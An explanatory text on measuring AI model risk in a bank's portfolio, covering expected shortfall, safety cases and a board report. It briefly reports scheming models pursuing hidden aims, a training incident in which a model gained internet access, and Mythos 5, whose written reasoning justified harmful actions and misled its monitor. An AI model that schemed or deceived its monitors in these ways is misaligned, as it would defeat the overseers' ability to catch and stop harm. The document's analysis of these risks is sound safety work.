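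Each model contributes about 0.09 failures (1.7/20) to the ES in A and 0.4 (8/20) in B. In C, one model contributes the entire ES of 1 and the other 19 contribute nothing. The breakdown therefore shows which model is bad in C, the portfolio that ranked as safest by total ES.

It is less helpful for B. The ES is £80 million, so dividing it equally assigns £4 million to each of the 20 models. This suggests that withdrawing any one model would remove £4 million of tail risk. In the earlier example, withdrawing one would remove none, because the bank would still lose £200 million if the remaining 19 failed together.

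A breakdown by cause works better for this portfolio, since it would attribute the whole £80 million to the base model. The risk team can produce one by recording the cause of each loss in its simulated years. Real losses often have several causes, and then the share assigned to each depends on a convention. If a disaster happens only when the base model is faulty and the backup is broken, fixing either one prevents the whole loss, so the savings from the two repairs add up to twice the loss.

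### Safety cases

The figures so far describe how much could go wrong. A safety case, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it, is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that releasing a system in a particular way would be safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that such cases come from industries where failures can kill people.

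The main claim in a case for portfolio B might be that the bank can survive any single fault. Three smaller claims could support it: the bank has listed every shared component, no component can stop more than ten models, and staff can take over the work of any ten. Tests show that the base model can stop all 20, so the second claim is false, and evidence that each model works well cannot make up for that.

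Writing the argument out also lets a reviewer find a missing step, which isn't possible with an average of test scores because it contains no steps. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example about scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims. One branch of the argument relied on the claim that scheming can't cause harm unless the model understands its situation and can act unnoticed, but it didn't prove that every route to harm requires both. The complete case fixed this by going through the routes separately and adding controls.

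According to the same paper, safety cases for separate components are typically combined into one for the whole application. The combined case still needs its own evidence about how the components interact. Sound cases for all 20 models in B would not make a sound case for the portfolio, because each could rely on the assumption that the base model works.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run using reinforcement learning continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that AI models are hard to cover as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants because new abilities emerge at each level.

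OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The company relies on four layers of protection: the model's alignment, limits on what it can reach, filters that block dangerous actions, and monitoring.

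An incident on 20 September shows how specific the claims in a safety case need to be. A model in training got limited internet access through a configuration fault. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. The claim "Staff can stop an escaped job" was true but omitted how long it would take. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A complete case also needs evidence about how quickly people decide to give that order.

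As with the models in A and B, the combined risk depends on whether the layers fail independently. If each of four layers independently missed 10% of dangerous actions, all four would miss only one in 10,000. But one cause can make several layers fail, as when Mythos 5's written reasoning helped it justify harmful actions and also misled the monitor that read that reasoning. A safety case that multiplies the four miss rates needs evidence that the layers fail independently.

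If a safety case requires eight claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, there is only a 66% chance that all eight are. The company that wants to release the model also usually writes the case. Outside checks can help, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four groups, including METR, would independently evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A director who sees only "safety case accepted" still has just a summary, but somebody can inspect the argument behind it.

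### A one-page report on portfolio B

A board report can combine these methods and stay short. Suppose the bank's staff disconnected the base model in a test environment and all 20 models stopped. The page for portfolio B could look like this.

| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1% yearly chance of severe failure per model | Judgement, since the base model has never failed |
| Worst model | 1%, shared by all 20 | The same judgement |
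| Loss if the shared part fails | All 20 models stop, at a cost of £200 million | Test for the number of models, judgement for the cost |
| Gates breached | One of two. The base model can stop 20 models, and the limit is ten | Test for the 20, judgement for the limit |
| Not tested | Wrong answers without an outage, failure on the busiest day of the year, and whether a second base model has the same faults | Judgement about which gaps matter |
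| Proposed action | Move ten models to a second base model for £500,000 a year | Calculation from the entries above |

The first two rows look reassuring, and without the third and fourth the board would have no reason to act. For portfolio C, the worst-model row would show 20%, which would breach the other gate. Portfolio A would meet both gates, and staff would record in the shared-parts row that they had looked for a shared part and found none.

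Most of the page is based on judgement, so the board should know how wrong the judgements could be before the proposed action became a mistake. The second base model is worth its price as long as the yearly chance of a fault in each base model is above about 0.28%, so the decision would stand even if the engineers' estimate of 1% were more than three times too high. It would also stand if the £200 million figure were much too high, because the break-even figure worked out earlier is about £70 million.

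The third gap in the testing matters more because the calculation assumes that the two base models fail independently, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If a share s of each base model's faults also occurred in the other, the expected yearly cost with two base models would be roughly £0.7 million + s × £1.8 million. Doing nothing costs £2 million, so adding the second base model saves money unless more than about 70% of the faults are shared. Before it signs the contract, the bank can run both base models on the same difficult cases and replace the assumption in the report with a measured result.
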